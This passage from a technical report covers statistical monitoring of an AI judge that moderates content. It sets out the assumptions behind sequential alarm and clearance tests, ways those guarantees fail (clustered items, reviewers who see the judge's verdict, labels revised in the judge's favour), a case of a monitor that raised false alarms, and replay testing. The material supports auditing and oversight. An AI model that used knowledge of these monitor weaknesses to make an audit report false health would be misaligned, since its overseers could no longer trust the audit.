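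Regulators worry about a slower problem called "bio-creep", in which each approved update is slightly worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which this happened regularly under approval policies without error guarantees. Policies that limited the error rate controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates. The moderation plan also guards against bio-creep by comparing every version with the same 80% rather than with its predecessor.

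*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual online testing methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. The clearance budgets above allow traffic to change from one version to the next, because each trial requires only that its labels be a random sample of current traffic.

The choice depends on why the team is running another trial. For routine updates by a team whose versions usually pass, a separate 5% guarantee is reasonable as long as the alarm test continues. A shrinking budget is better when earlier versions have failed and the team keeps trying to repair the same fault. It should also apply when a single false clearance would do serious harm, since the extra 139 labels for a tenth version are few compared with the 10,000 that people already provide each day during a suspension.

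## Testing the monitor before relying on it

The error limits in the earlier sections follow from theorems, so they hold only if the audit meets the theorems' assumptions. An auditor can check some of these assumptions in the audit's records and the rest by running the whole audit on artificial streams with a known agreement rate.

### What the guarantee assumes

The moderation audit depends on three conditions:

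- **Known audit probabilities.** The auditor knows each verdict's chance of selection. This chance is above zero and does not depend on what the reviewer will decide.
- **Predictable choices.** Every bet, prediction and audit probability uses only information from before the label it applies to.
- **The right mean under the null hypothesis.** If the judge is healthy, each new label has at least a 90% chance of agreement, given all the earlier labels. If the judge is failing, the chance is at most 80%.

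The labels do not need to be identically distributed, and a second model that helps choose items or correct the estimate does not need to be accurate. According to *Who Drifted*, scores need fixed bounds but do not need a normal distribution or constant variance.

### Signs that an assumption has failed

A faulty draw changes the make-up of the sample. If the judge removes 10% of all posts, a month's 1,200 audited verdicts should include roughly 100 to 140 removals. A sample with only 70 is not random, perhaps because the review tool cannot display videos. To check predictability, an engineer can recalculate the wealth from the logs, using only records older than each label. If the result differs from the reported wealth, later information has probably entered the calculation.

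Bursts of near-identical items can break the third condition. Suppose posts arrive in runs of ten near-copies, and the judge is right about every post in 90% of the runs and wrong about every post in the others. If reviewers label four whole runs (40 consecutive posts), one bad run multiplies the alarm wealth by up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The chance of a false alarm on the first day is then 34%, although the judge agrees with people on 90% of posts. Disagreements that come in clusters are a sign of this problem. Among 400 labels from these runs, about 36 neighbouring pairs would both be disagreements, compared with about four if the labels were independent. Drawing the 40 posts at random from the whole day solves the problem, because one label then barely changes the odds for the next.

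Differences between reviewers can have a similar effect. Suppose three reviewers agree with the judge on 95% of posts and a stricter one on 75%, for an average of 90%. If the team assigns posts at random, each label has a 90% chance of agreeing with the judge. But if the stricter reviewer works alone on Sundays, the alarm wealth reaches 20 after only about 35 labels, so the schedule can cause an alarm in one day. Comparing agreement rates by reviewer reveals this cause.

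Labels can arrive late, and they can also change after they arrive. Suppose a judge agrees with 80% of the human labels. If experts recheck only the disagreements and overturn half of those human labels, recorded agreement rises to 90% and the judge passes its clearance test after about 82 labels, even though nobody has checked the agreements for similar mistakes. A sign of this problem is that nearly all revisions favour the judge. The plan should therefore specify which stage of review produces the final label, and experts should recheck a random sample of both agreements and disagreements.

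If the team changes the test's level after seeing results, the labels won't reveal the change, so checking for it requires a dated plan that nobody can edit. Setting an allowance after the outcome, as in one of Dubey and Huo's simulations, is a related mistake.

### Reviewers who see the judge's verdict

A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict may accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, five people assigned themes to each of 200 quotes from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When people saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. GPT-4's measured F1 score, which combines missed and wrongly assigned labels on a scale from 0 to 1,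 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels had not changed. The suggestions did not make people faster.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect from showing annotators the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels. Agreement was only slightly lower when they couldn't see those labels, and the work took about 50% longer. The first phase of that comparison covered only 40 texts. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that model hints hardly changed agreement between annotators of hate speech (kappa was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without). An audit, however, measures agreement with the model rather than between annotators.

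The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues used a subjective task with many possible labels, so the effect on "allow" or "remove" decisions may be weaker. But if reviewers accept the judge's verdict in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, a judge with 80% agreement appears to have 90%, and collecting more labels does not correct the error. To measure the effect, a team that has been showing verdicts can hide them for a random half of the posts. About 220 labels in each half, or 11 days of auditing in total, give a 90% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% agreement.

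*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges for clinical notes, calls a review "endorsement" if the reviewer can see the judge's verdict and "measurement" if the verdict is hidden. The validation in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) is a good model for measurement. The study sampled 320 chatbot answers, each with a known selection probability of 12.5%. Two annotators saw only an anonymous ID, the question and the answer, and a third, also blinded, settled their six disagreements about yes-or-no labels. The confidence intervals for agreement allowed for clusters of related answers.

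### A monitor that fired on every real stream

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested an anytime-valid monitor inside a working system and found that its guarantee did not hold there. Three forecasting models each predicted the next 96 values of a series, and a Kalman filter, which updates its estimates after each observation, learned to correct the forecasts. The monitor scored each forecast error, ranked the score among the previous 250, and bet on unusually large errors. It fired when its wealth reached 20. The filter then temporarily gave more weight to new data so that it would adapt faster.

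These bets are fair if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same scores is equally likely. Han and Qu ran the monitor with and without this condition.

| Data | Runs in which the monitor fired |
|---|---|
| Independent synthetic scores, sent straight to the monitor | At most 1 of 60 |
| Synthetic data without drift, sent through the whole system | 60 of 60 |
| Five real series, including weather, electricity and traffic | 135 of 135 |

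The 135 runs combine the five series with three forecasting models, three versions of the system and three random seeds. If the scores had been exchangeable, the monitor would have been expected to fire in at most about seven of these runs. The real series may have contained genuine changes, so the second row is stronger evidence of false alarms. Its data had no drift, yet the monitor fired 33 to 42 times per run. Replacing the monitor with e-detectors did not help, because they raised alarms in all 135 real runs, even with a threshold of 100,000.

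The response to these alarms did further damage. Han and Qu had added the monitor because the filter had once produced a brief, extreme error on the weather series. During the build-up to that error, the monitor fired every five to ten steps and kept the response active. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor, and the final average error rose from 0.36 to between 2.6 and 3.1. With the other two models, the error grew so large that all six runs had to stop.

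Han and Qu traced the failure to one part of the response, which raised the filter's uncertainty estimate. That part alone reproduced all six failures, while another part, which treated the series as more changeable, caused none. The system also limited the influence of isolated extreme errors. This limit had no statistical guarantee, but it worked well. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the labels with isolated spikes, the unprotected filter's error more than quadrupled on two series. With this limit alone, the error rose by 11% to 15%.

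### Reused labels

The follow-up by Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, identified one cause. The system made a new 96-step forecast at every step, so the outcomes used to score two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 values. One large surprise therefore affected 96 scores in a row. If the underlying errors are independent, the correlation between scores *k* steps apart is

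(96 − *k*)/96 for *k* < 96, and 0 for *k* ≥ 96.

To isolate this effect, they simulated forecasts with the true model and no learning. A textbook version of the monitor crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when outcomes overlapped. Han and colleagues prove that using only every 96th forecast restores the guarantee in this simple case.

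On the real series, crossings became more common as the same number of scores was clustered more closely. Single scores 96 steps apart led to a crossing in about 3% of cases, bursts of two in 16%, bursts of four in 37% and bursts of 16 in 70%. These percentages are only descriptive, because many cases came from the same series.

Overlap was only one cause of the alarms. In the synthetic runs without drift, the filter was still estimating how noisy the data were, and changes in that estimate also set off the monitor. When Han and colleagues fixed the noise estimate in advance, the monitor fired in only 1 to 3 of 60 runs. On the real series, fixing the estimate made no difference, and even the errors of the uncorrected forecasting models set off the monitor.

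### What carries over to a judge audit

The forecasting monitor that raised the 135 alarms tested whether the order of the scores mattered, so any dependence between them could set it off. The agreement test depends only on each label's chance of agreement, which may vary as long as it stays at or above 90%, so the alarms do not mean that it will fail in the same way. Random draws also give each label its own post, so consecutive labels do not overlap.

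Audited items can still overlap if they share material. If a judge rates a customer conversation after every message, and one human label serves for ten successive verdicts, the auditor should either draw one verdict per conversation or treat the average agreement within a conversation as a single observation. With the average, ten shared disagreements double the alarm wealth instead of multiplying it by 1,024.

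Needless re-tuning can likewise make a healthy judge worse. Frequent updates can also hide a change. After an artificial, lasting shift in the forecasting data, a detector that monitored the uncorrected model raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while one that monitored the continually updated system raised none. A team that often re-tunes its judge could therefore keep the launch version running in the background and compare both versions with the same human labels.

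### Replaying the audit

A replay test sends artificial streams through the complete audit, including the random draw, the label queue, the wealth calculation and the automatic responses:

1. Collect posts with a stored judge verdict and a final human label, and separate the agreements from the disagreements.
2. Build streams with exactly 90% agreement by drawing each post from the disagreements with a probability of 10%. Count the false alarms.
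3. Build streams with exactly 80% agreement and count the false clearances.
4. Build streams that stay at 95% for 125 days and then fall to 80%. Measure the time from the drop to the alarm, and from the alarm until people take over.
5. Repeat the fourth step with a drop in only one language or class of post.

With the constant bets from earlier sections and thresholds of 20, about 4% of streams at 90% should cause a false alarm, and just under 5% of those at 80% should cause a false clearance. If 1,000 streams at 90% cause no false alarms, the alarm is probably broken. A restarted test with a threshold of 10,000 should take about 207 labels, or just over five days, to detect the sudden drop.

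The fifth step is necessary because sensitivity can differ greatly between groups. In *Who Drifted*, the share of quality declines that the product monitor detected ranged from 0% to 100% across 28 combinations of topic and scoring criterion.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* reports a replay test with 250 simulated streams of 100 batches and 40 human labels per batch. Without drift, the two anytime-valid monitors raised almost no false alarms, while repeated ordinary intervals exceeded the 20% error budget. The test also raised the error rate by 12.5 to 22.5 percentage points from the 26th batch onward and measured how often and how soon each valid monitor detected the increase.

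However, its false-alarm test was too easy. The true error rate was 30%, below the alarm level of 35%, where false alarms are most likely. In the moderation audit, for example, if a programming mistake set the alarm threshold at 5 instead of 20, a judge at exactly 90% would cause a false alarm in about 16% of streams. A judge at 95% would cause one in less than 2%, so a replay at 95% could easily miss the mistake.

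### What a replay can prove

A small number of clean runs proves little. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 60 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%.

A monitor with a true failure rate of 4.9% would still have a 5% chance of passing all 60 runs. The next table gives the same kind of bound for other results.

| Runs | False alarms | Upper bound on the true rate |
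|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 2 | 10.1% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 5.2% |
| 3,700 | 148 | 4.6% |

Li's anchor monitor raised two false alarms in 60 unchanged streams, so those runs alone do not quite establish its 10% false-alarm limit. Support for that limit comes mainly from the proof. If a monitor's true false-alarm rate is 4%, it takes about 3,700 runs to have a 90% chance of showing that the rate is below 5%, and a computer can easily simulate that many.

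Replaying the same 500 launch items 3,700 times tests the software thoroughly, but it adds no new kinds of post and no new reviewers. Han and colleagues likewise say that their random seeds are "not independent datasets". Their evidence covers only five real series, however many runs they made. An auditor should therefore also replay recorded weeks in their original order, with the actual delays and reviewer assignments, and look for the signs of failure described above.

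### Questions for the team

A reviewer can put these questions to a team that says its judge is "continuously validated":

- How do you choose the verdicts that people label, and where do you record each one's audit probability?
- Can reviewers see the judge's verdict, or guess it from the queue a post is in?
- How many selected items never received a label, and how many labels changed afterwards in the judge's favour?
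- When did you fix the healthy and failing levels, and what have you changed since the first label?
- Does your 5% apply to each check, to each version of the judge or to the whole life of the audit?
- How many streams did you replay at exactly the healthy and failing levels, and how many ended in a wrong decision?
- If agreement fell from 95% to 80% tonight, when would you know? How much longer would it take if only your smallest language were affected?
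- What happens automatically after an alarm, and what did that response do to a healthy judge in your replays?
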